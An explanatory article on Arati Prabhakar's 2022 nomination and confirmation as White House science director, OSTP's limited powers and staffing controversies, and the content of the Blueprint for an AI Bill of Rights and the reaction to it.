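# Arati Prabhakar's 2022 appointment as White House science director and early AI priorities

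## What does the White House science office do, and why did it need a new director in 2022?

Arati Prabhakar, an American engineer, directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) from October 2022 until Joe Biden's presidency ended in January 2025. Biden nominated Prabhakar in June 2022, the Senate confirmed the nomination on 22 September, and Prabhakar took office on 3 October. The next day OSTP released the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding document on how software that makes or informs decisions about people should treat them. OSTP staff had prepared the Blueprint before Prabhakar took office. Any OSTP director's ability to act on artificial intelligence (AI) depends on the office's modest powers and on access to the president, which no law guarantees.

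### An office that advises and coordinates

Congress created OSTP in 1976. Richard Nixon had abolished the previous White House science advisory structure, and earlier boards and committees had lasted only as long as a president wanted them, so Congress established the new office by law. It placed OSTP in the Executive Office of the President, the group of staff bodies that serve the president directly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2023), a guide for members of Congress, the director's legal duties are to advise the president on the scientific side of national problems, evaluate the federal research effort, help with research budgets, and help the president lead and coordinate the agencies' research programmes.

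None of these duties gives OSTP power over private companies. It does not license products, write binding rules for an industry or fine anyone; regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission do that. To change how companies behave, OSTP can publish a policy framework or try to persuade an agency with regulatory authority to act. The Congressional Research Service cites the Blueprint as an example of such a framework.

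OSTP has more leverage over federal agencies, much of it through the budget. Each year OSTP and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which assembles the president's spending proposals, write a joint memorandum on research priorities. Agencies refer to the memorandum when they draft their budgets, and OSTP then works with OMB to check whether the requests match it. But OSTP does not review the agencies' proposals before they go to OMB, and the president, the OMB director and the Cabinet make the final choices.

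The office can sometimes go further and set terms for federally funded research. In August 2022 it announced that by 2026 every federal agency must require free public access to articles from research it pays for (Will Thomas, American Institute of Physics, *Prabhakar Confirmed as OSTP Director*, 2022). The same month, Congress used the CHIPS and Science Act to tell OSTP to issue uniform policies for the research agencies on issues such as research security. These rules bind people who take federal research money, so a software company that takes none can ignore them.

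Much of the remaining work is getting agencies to talk to each other. This formally happens through the National Science and Technology Council, which Bill Clinton set up in 1993. The president chairs the council and Cabinet secretaries are members, but people of that rank rarely attend, and OSTP staff run its committees with agency officials. Senator Mark Warner described the need for this coordination at Prabhakar's confirmation hearing in July 2022 (printed record: Senate Commerce Committee, *Nomination of Dr. Arati Prabhakar*, 2024). He said China had a list of the technologies it wanted to dominate, while the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, the Commerce Department and OSTP each had a different one. Warner thought that OSTP, "when properly led", might be the only body able to look across all of them.

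AI belonged mainly to OSTP's technology team, one of six policy teams under Biden. The team housed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office, which coordinates federal work on AI. The US Chief Technology Officer is supposed to lead the team, but Biden had not nominated anyone for that job. By law, OSTP has five Senate-confirmed posts, and in June 2023 only Prabhakar's was filled, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2023). A month earlier, the government's advisory committee on AI had urged the president to appoint a technology officer immediately, partly to ensure consistent AI policy across the executive branch. Deputies who did not need Senate confirmation ran the teams. The Congressional Research Service notes that such deputies sometimes have less influence with Senate-confirmed officials elsewhere,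 which matters because OSTP works largely by persuasion.

### A small budget and a borrowed staff

Congress gave OSTP about $6.7 million for fiscal year 2022 and just under $8 million for 2023. The 2022 money paid for the equivalent of 26 full-time employees, yet a staff list of 20 October 2022, less than three weeks into Prabhakar's tenure, had 136 names. The first figure measures paid hours over a year rather than people on a given day, but that difference can't explain so large a gap.

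Borrowed staff make up most of the difference. Civil servants come on loan from other agencies, which usually keep paying them. Scientists and engineers come on fellowships, often funded by academic societies or foundations. Others come under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets universities, state governments and certain nonprofits lend employees to federal agencies for a time; OSTP or the home organisation may pay them, or the two may split the cost. Earlier administrations also relied on borrowed staff, who made up more than half of OSTP under George W. Bush and in Donald Trump's first term, and about two-thirds under Bill Clinton and Barack Obama.

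The practice gives a tiny office expertise that it could not otherwise afford. It also means that many of the staff leave after a year or two, taking their knowledge of the office with them, and that someone outside the government may be paying a person who helps shape government policy.

### Director, science adviser and Cabinet member

The OSTP director and the president's science adviser are legally separate jobs, though news reports tend to treat them as one. Congress created the directorship, and the Senate must confirm whoever holds it. The science adviser's formal title is Assistant to the President for Science and Technology. The president alone decides whether to give that title to the OSTP director, give it to someone else or leave it unused. George H. W. Bush, Clinton and Obama each had one person in both jobs. Under George W. Bush, and in Trump's first term, the OSTP director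 did not hold the adviser's title.

The adviser title can bring more status and easier access to the president. Its holder also co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. The title may also make it slightly harder for Congress to compel a director to testify, because the executive branch has argued that lawmakers cannot compel testimony from a president's close advisers. Congressional committees, and the only court to address the question directly, have rejected that argument.

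Biden gave the OSTP director Cabinet rank in 2021, making him the first president to include a science adviser in the Cabinet. The Cabinet consists of the vice president, the heads of the 15 executive departments and other senior officials the president chooses. The rank brings a seat at Cabinet meetings and presumably makes department secretaries more likely to listen to the director. But the Cabinet is an advisory body, so membership gave the director no authority over companies or other agencies, and it did not change the duties Congress set in 1976. Later presidents can withhold the rank. Trump did not include the OSTP director in his 2025 Cabinet, and Michael Kratsios, whom the Senate confirmed that March, has held the post without it.

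At the July 2022 hearing, Prabhakar offered an explanation for Biden's decision. She recalled him saying in the Oval Office that science and technology were so vital to the country and its future that the position needed to be elevated. Her explanation is very general, and she gave it to senators whose votes she needed, but there is no obvious reason to doubt it.

Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, pressed Prabhakar to be more concrete about how a scientist in the Cabinet would see the next technological move coming and get the whole government to respond, for instance on cybersecurity. Prabhakar replied that research would always be necessary because it produces better and more automated defences, but that many breaches happen in organisations that already knew what to do and had failed to install a patch or change a procedure because they lacked incentives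 or attention. Science "opens doors", Prabhakar said, "but by itself, it can't do anything". According to the committee's record, Prabhakar promised to use the Cabinet position to connect research with the parts of government that put it into practice. Cantwell suggested publishing a national review, like one the Energy Department had once produced. Prabhakar liked the idea but added that a report has to come with "direct persuasion".

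That is a realistic reading of the job, because an official who cannot give orders to the Treasury or the Commerce Department has to persuade them, and it helps to sit at the same table. Neither Prabhakar's account of Biden's reasons nor the exchange with Cantwell mentioned AI.

### The resignation of Eric Lander

Eric Lander was the first person to hold all three positions. He was a mathematician and geneticist who had helped lead the Human Genome Project and founded the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre in Massachusetts. His confirmation took months, partly because senators wanted to know about his meetings with the financier Jeffrey Epstein, a convicted sex offender. Lander took the oath in June 2021 and served for eight months.

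In 2021 the White House opened an internal review after a workplace complaint. The two-month review concluded that Lander had bullied Rachel Wallace, OSTP's former general counsel, according to Politico's reporting as summarised in The Week's *'Everyone is afraid of him'*. The reviewers also found credible evidence that Lander and other OSTP leaders had treated staff disrespectfully, but no credible evidence of sex discrimination. They judged that reassigning the employee who had complained was appropriate. The White House told Lander to change and said it would monitor the result.

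On Friday 4 February 2022, Lander apologised to the staff in writing. Politico published the findings on Monday the 7th, and for most of that day the White House stood by its decision to keep Lander on. This was awkward because Biden had told appointees on Inauguration Day that if he heard any of them treat a colleague with disrespect, "I will fire you on the spot." The American Association for the Advancement of Science withdrew Lander's invitation to speak at its annual meeting, and WBUR's *Former Broad Director Eric Lander resigns as White House science adviser* (2022) describes consternation inside the White House and among its allies. Lander resigned on Monday evening, effective no later than 18 February. In the resignation letter, which Michigan Public's *Top White House science adviser announces resignation after reports of bullying* (2022) quotes at length, Lander conceded that some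 remarks to staff had "crossed the line". Lander's was the first Cabinet-level departure of Biden's presidency.

The White House had known the findings before that Monday and had thought corrective measures were enough, but publication made that position untenable. The Democratic chair and the senior Republican of the House science committee asked Biden for the report the same day, and in March House Republicans demanded to know why the White House had not asked Lander to go sooner. At the July hearing, Senator Roger Wicker, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, said that Prabhakar's first job would be to make sure everyone at OSTP was treated fairly and with dignity. Prabhakar had come prepared for this and told the senators that "people will be my first priority".

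### The Schmidt money

The borrowed staff caused a second controversy. On 28 March 2022 Politico reported that Schmidt Futures, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's philanthropic venture, had indirectly paid two people while they worked at OSTP, including, for six weeks, the chief of staff. The money went through the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that ran a fund for placing experts in government, and the experts then went to OSTP under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. According to Thomas, some of Lander's clashes with OSTP's lawyers had been about these arrangements. Thomas also noted that Schmidt had given $150 million in 2021 to the Broad Institute, Lander's former employer.

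Critics saw a conflict of interest, particularly over AI. Ben Winters, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, pointed out that Schmidt was heavily invested in AI companies while also influencing federal AI policy (Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*). The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, argued that people paid with Schmidt money could shape policy in fields where he stood to profit.

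Schmidt Futures denied any undue influence. It said that it was one of more than 20 contributors to the fund, that OSTP was "chronically underfunded", and that the law behind the office allowed the practice. Its legal argument was reasonable, because the statute tells the director to use the services and personnel of public and private organisations, with their consent, "to the fullest extent possible". But permission to borrow staff does not settle who should pay them, especially when the person borrowed is the chief of staff. The critics were describing an opportunity for influence, which is a weaker charge than showing that a particular decision had changed.

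When Wicker raised the subject at the hearing, Prabhakar said it made sense that Congress had designed OSTP to have a modest budget and to draw on people from elsewhere. But Prabhakar added that even the appearance of a conflict of interest would damage the office, because outsiders would stop believing that their ideas were considered fairly. In January 2023, Senator Charles Grassley asked Prabhakar in a letter for the records of OSTP's borrowed staff by 24 January. Grassley's office had received nothing by 6 February.

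### Two people for one job

On 16 February 2022, Biden split the job between two people. Alondra Nelson, a sociologist and OSTP's deputy director for science and society, would carry out the duties of director. Francis Collins, a geneticist who had recently stepped down after 12 years as head of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), would act as science adviser and co-chair the outside advisory council. Both were to serve until the Senate confirmed a permanent leader.

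The White House's *President Biden Announces OSTP Leadership* (2022) justified the split by citing the importance of a strong OSTP and listing tasks that needed the president's particular attention. Apart from the advisory council, these were all biomedical: a new health research agency called ARPA-H, the Cancer Moonshot and the search for a new NIH director. The list suits Collins's background but does not quite explain why one person could not do both jobs. OSTP did not answer when Nature asked, in a report that also appeared in Scientific American as *Two Scientists Will Replace U.S. Science Adviser Eric Lander*. Kenneth Bernard, a biodefence researcher who had worked for several administrations, guessed that Collins, who had just retired, might not have wanted to manage an office. Neal Lane, Clinton's former science adviser, accepted the split only as a stopgap. He said the OSTP director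 should always be the president's science adviser because no other agency had the expertise to advise on all of science and technology.

As a result, AI policy work stayed with Nelson during the interim, which lasted seven and a half months. Her official biography from that period, NITRD's *Alondra Nelson*, lists a "Bill of Rights for an Automated Society" among the office's projects. When Prabhakar took over in October, she reunited the roles of director and adviser and held the Cabinet seat that came with them, and Nelson returned to the post of deputy director.

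## How was Arati Prabhakar nominated and confirmed?

Few senators doubted that Prabhakar was qualified to run OSTP. The Senate had confirmed her unanimously for another science post in 1993, and in 2022 the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee praised her experience while asking for a delay. But the Senate confirmed her by only 56 votes to 40, after some sharp exchanges about natural gas at her hearing and a late objection over abortion.

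### A career in applied research

Prabhakar came to the United States from India at age three and grew up in Chicago and in Lubbock, Texas. She earned an electrical engineering degree at Texas Tech University and then became the first woman to earn a doctorate in applied physics at the California Institute of Technology. Thomas (2022), in *Biden picks former NIST and DARPA head Arati Prabhakar as science adviser*, dates the doctorate to 1985, but Prabhakar's own answers to the Senate give 1984. She told an interviewer in 2020 that graduate school had mostly taught her that academic research was not for her. She said she preferred engineering's verbs, "solve and create", to science's "know and understand".

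Her first job was at the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress and has since been abolished. She studied the microelectronics industry there when American chipmakers were worried about Japanese competition. The office had to stay neutral about what lawmakers should conclude, which did not suit her, and in 1986 she moved to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research.

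At DARPA, Prabhakar managed government support for a consortium of semiconductor companies and a programme on gallium arsenide, an alternative to silicon. The programme led to a political row in 1990, when DARPA put $4 million into a startup called Gazelle Microcircuits in exchange for access to its intellectual property. President George H. W. Bush opposed industrial policy, or government backing for chosen companies or industries, and DARPA's director, Craig Fields, soon lost his job. Prabhakar stayed at DARPA, where Fields's successor made her the first head of a new microelectronics office.

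In 1993 Bill Clinton chose Prabhakar, then 34, to direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency. She was the first woman to lead it. Congress had recently given NIST two programmes that helped companies directly, one by funding early-stage technology and the other by assisting smaller manufacturers. Clinton wanted both to grow fast, and by 1995 they took up more than half of the agency's budget. Republicans, who were hostile to NIST's parent, the Commerce Department, took control of Congress that year. The expansion slowed, and Prabhakar left in 1997.

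She then spent 15 years in Silicon Valley, first as an executive at two companies and later as a venture capitalist. In 2012 she returned to DARPA as director, with a budget of almost $3 billion, and two years later she set up an office for biological technologies. The White House's *President Biden to Nominate Dr. Arati Prabhakar* (2022) credited DARPA under her leadership with starting the work on messenger RNA that made a fast COVID-19 vaccine possible. Thomas says, more cautiously, that DARPA's work on rapid vaccines and antibody treatments proved urgently relevant in the pandemic. Prabhakar left DARPA in January 2017 and later founded Actuate, a nonprofit that started with three employees and tries to use philanthropic money to develop technology for problems such as climate change and health.

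This record suited Biden's plans in 2022 unusually well. Congress was close to passing large subsidies for semiconductor manufacturing, the kind of policy Fields had lost his job over, and Biden was setting up ARPA-H on the DARPA model. Prabhakar had also lobbied members of Congress for a new technology directorate at the National Science Foundation, according to Cantwell, and had helped to shape it. Her expertise was in getting the government to develop technology and put it to use, and she had much less experience regulating it.

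### The hearing of 20 July

Biden announced his choice of Prabhakar on 21 June 2022 and formally submitted the nomination the next day. The Commerce Committee, which had sent the administration a bipartisan letter in April asking it to hurry, held its hearing on 20 July. Warner introduced Prabhakar. Mac Thornberry, a Republican who had overseen DARPA as a House committee chairman, had planned to join him but caught COVID-19 and sent a warm written statement instead.

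The hearing lasted about an hour and a half, and much of it was friendly. Senators raised issues affecting their own states, such as chemical contamination in Michigan and the location of Arctic research, and Prabhakar promised to work with them.

Lander's treatment of staff came up at the hearing and in the written questions that followed. Cantwell wrote that the White House investigation had found complaints from fourteen OSTP employees, and asked how Prabhakar would restore trust. Prabhakar replied that she would first listen to the staff to learn what had happened and what work remained, and would make clear that she expected a high standard of mutual respect. She thought Nelson had already laid a foundation for this.

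Wicker's question about conflicts of interest also concerned Prabhakar personally. In his opening statement, he referred to her "business ties" with Eric Schmidt, which Thomas takes to mean the support that Schmidt Futures had given to Actuate. In her answer, Prabhakar discussed conflicts of interest in general and did not mention Actuate or its funding. In her committee questionnaire, she said she had signed an ethics agreement with OSTP and would resolve any conflict under its terms. Nobody pressed her further, and Schmidt did not come up again in the written questions.

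Wicker also asked about research security, the effort to stop foreign governments from exploiting federally funded research. Prabhakar said that competition with China had created real problems, but that the most fundamental research should stay open, with more protection as work moved towards a product. She also warned against pursuing individual scientists who had done nothing wrong. In her written answers, she supported OSTP's work on a directive that Trump had issued in his last days in office to standardise what researchers must disclose.

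Senator Deb Fischer, a Nebraska Republican who had worked with Prabhakar while she was at DARPA, asked what she had learned from the "third offset strategy", a Pentagon effort in the mid-2010s to regain a technological lead. Prabhakar recalled that military leaders had been focused on the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and then saw that China had become much more powerful. She thought the military needed to improve continually, because a fixed set of new weapons would not stay ahead for long when everyone could buy advanced components. She admitted that these ideas were five years old.

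### Natural gas and "settled science"

Ted Cruz of Texas asked the most hostile questions. He first asked whether "settled science" existed. Prabhakar said a scientific consensus could start to feel immutable but never fully was. Cruz then asked whether it was acceptable to question the long-term effects of giving children drugs as part of gender-affirming care. She called the subject complex, said respect for the people involved was fundamental, and said she would need to learn more. Cruz took this as a refusal to answer. Her response was somewhat inconsistent with what she had just told him about scientific inquiry, since she could have said that researchers may study the question without taking a position on the treatment.

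Cruz next asked for the main reason US carbon dioxide emissions had fallen over the previous 15 years. Prabhakar listed greater efficiency, changes in manufacturing and the adoption of renewable energy. Cruz called the answer "scientifically false" and said the main cause was natural gas replacing coal in electricity generation. Dan Sullivan of Alaska returned to the point later with a chart. This time Prabhakar called gas an important contribution, but she added that leaks from the gas supply might have cancelled some of the benefit. Sullivan told her she sounded like John Kerry, Biden's climate envoy.

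She gave a fuller answer in writing to John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat. She wrote that electricity had made more progress than any other sector, and that natural gas had played the biggest role in that progress. She cited a government estimate that the switch from coal to gas had avoided about 3 billion metric tons of carbon dioxide emissions between 2006 and 2019. Over the same years, the country emitted 96 billion metric tons of greenhouse gases. Methane, the main component of natural gas, is itself a greenhouse gas, so leaks offset part of the reduction.

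Cruz was therefore right that Prabhakar's first answer left out the largest factor in the power sector. But the senators also wanted her to conclude that the country should produce more gas, and she never did. When Cruz asked in writing whether she would advise Biden to increase production, she replied that she would advise him to assess the country's security, economic, environmental and equity goals together. She added that emissions from gas would have to fall close to zero within a few decades.

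### An objection over abortion

The committee met to vote on 27 July, a week after the hearing. At the hearing, senators had given Prabhakar until 1 August to answer written follow-up questions. She answered early, and Wicker had agreed to Cantwell's request for a quick vote, but he changed his mind on the morning of the meeting. Wicker (2022), in *Opening Statement*, said that concerns had arisen late the previous day about her answers on "right to life issues", and that the episode showed why the Senate should not rush nominations. He expected the nomination to stall, but thought it might go forward later if senators could ensure the survival of the Hyde Amendment, a provision in spending bills that bars the use of federal money for abortions.

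Wicker did not say which answers troubled him, but they were almost certainly those to Mike Lee, a Utah Republican. Lee's questions, printed at the end of the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing record, covered the Hyde Amendment, the use of fetal tissue from abortions in research, and several kinds of research on human embryos. Prabhakar wrote that Biden opposed the Hyde Amendment but recognised it as current law, and that she agreed with him. She supported the administration's decision to allow fetal tissue research again, because it might lead to treatments for diseases such as Alzheimer's. She also supported embryonic stem cell research within existing guidelines. She shared Lee's evident opposition to the genetic engineering of embryos.

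Congress, not OSTP, decides whether to keep the Hyde Amendment. Prabhakar shared the president's view of it, so it is hard to see how any Biden nominee could have satisfied Wicker completely. The questions on fetal tissue were closer to the director's job of coordinating federal research.

The committee approved the nomination that same day despite Wicker's objection. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2022) lists the result without a tally, and Thomas says only that the nomination "barely cleared" the committee. The committee had 14 members from each party, and a tie is not enough to approve a nominee, so at least one Republican must have supported Prabhakar or not voted. The most likely are Roy Blunt, Cynthia Lummis and Jerry Moran, committee members who later voted to confirm her.

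### The votes in the full Senate

Eight weeks later, on 21 September, the Senate voted for cloture, which ends debate and, for a nomination, needs only a simple majority. AI Analytics' *Senate Roll-Call #345* (2022), a copy of the official record, gives the result as 58 to 38. The Senate confirmed Prabhakar the next afternoon by 56 to 40, according to the floor log in Senate Democrats' *Roll call vote* (2022). Some reports misdate the confirmation, including Social Science Space's *Arati Prabhakar Named as Lead of White House's OSTP* (2022), which puts it on 20 September, the day before the cloture vote.

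Ten Republicans voted for Prabhakar: Blunt, Lummis and Moran, along with Richard Burr, Bill Cassidy, Susan Collins, Lisa Murkowski, Rob Portman, Mike Rounds and Thom Tillis. Joe Manchin of West Virginia was the only Democrat to vote against her. In a statement for the White House, Nelson called the confirmation "bipartisan", while FedScoop's *Arati Prabhakar confirmed as White House Office of Science and Tech Policy* called the vote "largely party-line". Both descriptions are fair. About four-fifths of the Republicans who voted opposed her, but with the Senate split 50–50 and Manchin opposed, she needed at least one Republican to win a vote of the full chamber.

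It is less certain why so many senators voted no. No Republican spoke against Prabhakar on the Senate floor, and Manchin's office did not reply to Thomas's request for an explanation. Manchin had worked with Wicker before to preserve the Hyde Amendment, so abortion is a plausible reason for his vote. For most of the Republicans, the only evidence is Wicker's statement in committee and the hostility of Cruz and Sullivan over energy. Some may have voted no because Biden had nominated her. Personal regard did not count for much, since Fischer had greeted Prabhakar as an old colleague in July but was not among the ten Republicans who voted for her.

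AI played no visible part in the opposition to Prabhakar. Several Republicans asked about it in their written questions, but none treated her answers as a reason to reject her. Wicker's remarks about Schmidt, who had invested in AI, came closest to an AI-related objection, but Wicker presented the issue as one of ethics and did not mention AI when he asked for a delay.

News reports and politicians also described the appointment's historic firsts imprecisely. Warner told the committee that Prabhakar would be the first woman of colour to lead OSTP, although Nelson, a Black woman, was leading it at the time. Bloomberg Law's *Senate Confirms Prabhakar to Lead White House Science Office* (2022) correctly described Prabhakar as the first woman, immigrant and person of colour the Senate had confirmed to lead the office. She took over from Nelson on 3 October.

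## What did the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights say, and what part did Prabhakar have in it?

Nelson and her staff produced the Blueprint. Prabhakar endorsed the project in writing as a nominee, but there is no sign that she wrote or revised any of the text. The 73-page document describes five protections for people seeking, for example, a job, a loan or medical care.

### From a magazine article to a White House document

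The project began publicly on 8 October 2021 with a Wired article, *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World* (Lander and Nelson, 2021). The article described health care algorithms that underestimated kidney disease in African Americans, which kept some of them from getting transplants, and hiring tools that rejected qualified people who did not resemble the existing staff. Lander and Nelson wanted a new bill of rights to guard against powerful technologies, as the original was adopted to guard against the powerful government Americans had just created.

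They suggested four rights as a start: to know when and how AI influences a decision that affects one's civil rights, to be free from AI that nobody has carefully audited, to be free from pervasive surveillance, and to have some recourse when an algorithm does harm. To enforce these rights, they suggested that the federal government could refuse to buy products that violated them, require its contractors to comply, or adopt new laws and regulations. The Blueprint expanded the rights but imposed none of the enforcement measures.

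Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who advised OSTP from May 2021 to August 2022, described the drafting in an interview published as Hendrix's *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). OSTP held listening sessions and public panels, met companies individually, and talked to a group of high school students who campaigned on the subject. It made one formal request for written comments, on biometrics, meaning technology that identifies people or infers things about them from their faces, voices or movements. Staff also went over the text with other parts of the government. Nelson later said that more than 30 agencies, departments and components were involved.

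The work took longer than OSTP had planned. In April 2022 Nelson said the document would come out in May, according to *Support the OSTP AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a page of letters and statements from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group. The group wrote to Nelson on 18 May to ask for concrete principles without qualifiers. In July, in the week of Prabhakar's hearing, it urged the Senate Commerce Committee to make sure she would commit to finishing the document. Venkatasubramanian said OSTP needed the time to make everyone in the government comfortable with the text, which is plausible given how many exceptions it contains.

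Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked for that commitment, though whether the group's letter prompted him is unclear. In written questions printed by the Senate Commerce Committee, he asked whether Prabhakar supported the work on an AI Bill of Rights and whether she would move forward with it. She answered yes to both. On the first question, she added that it was "up to us as a society" to use AI in ways that reflect American values, and that automated systems must protect everyone's civil rights. She did not discuss what the document should contain. The promise was easy to make because OSTP had meant to publish the document two months earlier.

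### Who spoke at the launch

OSTP released the Blueprint on Prabhakar's second day in office, while the Center for AI and Digital Policy was still collecting signatures for an open letter to her. In the letter, the group congratulated her on her confirmation, complained of a year's delay and asked her to carry the project forward. It welcomed the Blueprint on the day of its release.

Nelson signed the article announcing the document with Sorelle Friedler, a Haverford College computer scientist who was OSTP's assistant director for data and democracy, and Ami Fields-Meyer, chief of staff of the division that Nelson ran. In her speech at the launch, as published by the White House, Nelson thanked public servants across the administration but did not mention Prabhakar, the new director. The accompanying fact sheet quotes Nelson and Susan Rice, Biden's domestic policy adviser.

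None of these documents contains a statement from Prabhakar. In a list of releases that OSTP (2022) issued between 4 and 21 October, the first item in her name is a speech on the 21st. She may have made unpublished remarks at the launch event, but none have come to light. Her arrival probably did not determine the launch date. Nelson noted in her speech that the work had begun "one year ago this week", so OSTP seems to have been aiming for the anniversary. Prabhakar let the release go ahead, though as director she could presumably have held it back.

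### Which systems the Blueprint covers

OSTP's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) sets out a two-part test for which systems its protections should cover. First, it must be an automated system, which OSTP defined as any system, software or process that uses computation to determine outcomes, make or aid decisions, inform how a policy works in practice, collect data, or otherwise interact with people. The definition excludes background infrastructure such as web hosting and data storage. Second, it must have the potential to "meaningfully impact" people's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources. Rights include privacy, voting and free speech. Opportunities include housing, credit, education and employment, and critical resources include health care and government benefits.

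So the Blueprint would cover a simple points formula that ranks job applicants but not an advanced chess program. OSTP chose this approach because definitions of AI change quickly and because crude tools can do the same harm as sophisticated ones. In October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that what counted as AI that month could change by the next.

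### Five protections and one rejected applicant

Each protection comes with a short statement of principle and a longer technical companion, which gives examples of past harm, practical steps, and existing laws or practices that partly achieve the goal. One example is a hiring tool that learned from a company's mostly male workforce and marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Such a tool could put an applicant at the bottom of the list, so that she never gets an interview.

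The first protection is that systems should be safe and effective. Before anyone relies on the tool, the employer and the developer should consult the people it will affect, test it in conditions close to real use, and compare its results with those of the recruiters it would assist or replace. They should also be able to show that the data are relevant to the job, and a historical link with past hiring decisions is not enough by itself, so this requirement alone might have stopped the tool. If the tool performs worse than the recruiters, the employer should be prepared not to use it. If it passes, the employer should keep monitoring it and let independent evaluators examine it.

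The principle of protection from algorithmic discrimination covers the tool's use of the word "women's". The tool did not need data on the applicant's sex, because the word served as a proxy, a piece of information that closely tracks a characteristic such as sex or race. OSTP wanted developers to look for proxies and remove them, or at least stop them from carrying undue weight. Developers should also compare results between groups and choose the version of the tool with the least adverse impact. If a gap remains, whoever uses the tool should record it and justify continuing. Discrimination law already forbids some of what this tool did, but applicants usually invoke it after they have been rejected, whereas the Blueprint would have the employer look for the problem before rejecting anyone.

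Under the data privacy principle, the employer should collect only the information it strictly needs. OSTP classed employment as a sensitive domain, along with health, education, criminal justice and personal finance, which means tighter limits on reusing or selling the data. The applicant should be able to see what the employer holds about her and correct it. OSTP cited a worker who alleged that she lost a job offer because a company had supplied false data about her job title. The applicant should also be able to withdraw consent and have her data deleted, even from models trained on it where the law permits, though this is hard to do without retraining the model.

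The applicant may not know that the tool exists, and she cannot tell whether a person read her CV or an algorithm screened it out. OSTP therefore called notice a prerequisite for the other protections. Under the notice and explanation principle, the employer would tell her in advance that it uses the tool, name the companies responsible for it, and explain any rejection at the time or soon afterwards. The explanation should reflect the factors that actually affected the decision, so a form letter about strong competition would not be enough. For high-stakes uses, OSTP recommended only fully transparent models, whose behaviour people can explain in advance. Read literally, this would rule out many machine-learning systems in hiring, and it is one of the most demanding recommendations in the document.

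The last principle, human alternatives, consideration and fallback, would let the applicant ask for a person instead of the tool to assess her application, and have a trained person quickly review the rejection. But the right to opt out applies only "where appropriate", which depends on reasonable expectations in the context. An employer with 10,000 applications could argue that nobody expects a person to read them all. The applicant has a stronger case for human review of her rejection, because OSTP wanted humans to consider adverse decisions in sensitive domains.

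Nelson also used hiring as her example at the launch. She said a company could work out whether the fault lay in the data, the algorithm or the process and then redesign it. If the company refused, the applicant could do nothing under the Blueprint and would have to rely on existing law.

### No legal force, but a list of agency actions

OSTP said near the front of the Blueprint that the document "does not constitute U.S. government policy" and creates no right enforceable in court. Niloy Ray, a lawyer at a firm that represents employers, told HR Dive the same thing and added that it did not necessarily indicate future policy.

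To give the principles some practical weight, the administration announced actions at other agencies on the same day. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability* lists more than a dozen. The Department of Housing and Urban Development would publish guidance on algorithms that screen tenants, and the Department of Education would recommend how to use AI in teaching by early 2023. The Department of Health and Human Services had proposed a rule that would prohibit discrimination by algorithms in clinical decisions. The administration also promised new policies for buying AI, which loosely resembled Lander and Nelson's idea that the government should refuse to buy products that violated people's rights.

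The list mixes promises with things agencies had already done. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department, for instance, had issued guidance on hiring algorithms and disability in May. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had confirmed that existing law requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, even when they use a model too complex to understand. Officials expected enforcement to happen sector by sector in this way, according to Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* (2022). This approach leaves gaps wherever an agency lacks authority. Alex Engler, who studied AI policy at the Brookings Institution, pointed out to Hendrix that the employment commission could act against employers who used a hiring tool but not against the company that sold it.

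### The critics and the replies

Privacy advocates liked the principles and wanted to know how the government would enforce them. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said in the group's *White House Releases Long-Awaited "AI Bill of Rights" Document* (2022), "The White House has drawn up the blueprint, now it must build the framework." Axios noted that voluntary safeguards had little chance of working because companies were determined to deploy AI as fast as possible.

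Friedler answered this sort of criticism at a panel in December, transcribed as Brookings' *Unpacking the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). She did not claim that the principles were new. She said OSTP hoped to put the weight of the White House behind them and help people move from principles to practice. Engler agreed that this mattered because, although people in the field were tired of AI ethics statements, the Trump administration had issued two executive orders on AI without broadly setting out its risks to civil rights. Harlan Yu, who directed the civil rights group Upturn, welcomed the document because Biden had told agencies to write plans for racial equity, and only a few of those plans dealt with technology at all. He called the Blueprint "mile one of a long marathon" and said people would judge it by what agencies did next.

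Yu was much less happy with the exceptions, telling the panel he was "extremely troubled" by a disclaimer that seemed to exempt law enforcement and national security, where he thought people most needed protection. OSTP defended the exceptions in the disclaimer itself, saying that telling a suspect about a surveillance tool might expose sensitive methods, that agencies remained subject to the courts and existing privacy rules, and that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies had their own AI principles.

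This is a reasonable argument for delaying or limiting notice in some investigations, but a poor one for relaxing the other protections, since testing a tool for accuracy or racial bias need not reveal anything to a suspect. OSTP's examples of harm include an algorithm that kept sending police back to neighbourhoods they already patrolled, even when crime was higher elsewhere. Venkatasubramanian conceded in the Hendrix interview that there was "very little governance" of investigative technology. Yu thought the politics of the moment had required the disclaimer, and he still considered the document a major step forward.

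Within days, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a large business lobby, raised objections with Prabhakar. In its *Letter to Director Prabhakar* (2022), sent on 11 October, it congratulated her on her new post but complained that OSTP had not consulted openly enough, had defined automated systems too broadly, had called for independent audits before any standards for them existed, and had confused data privacy with AI.

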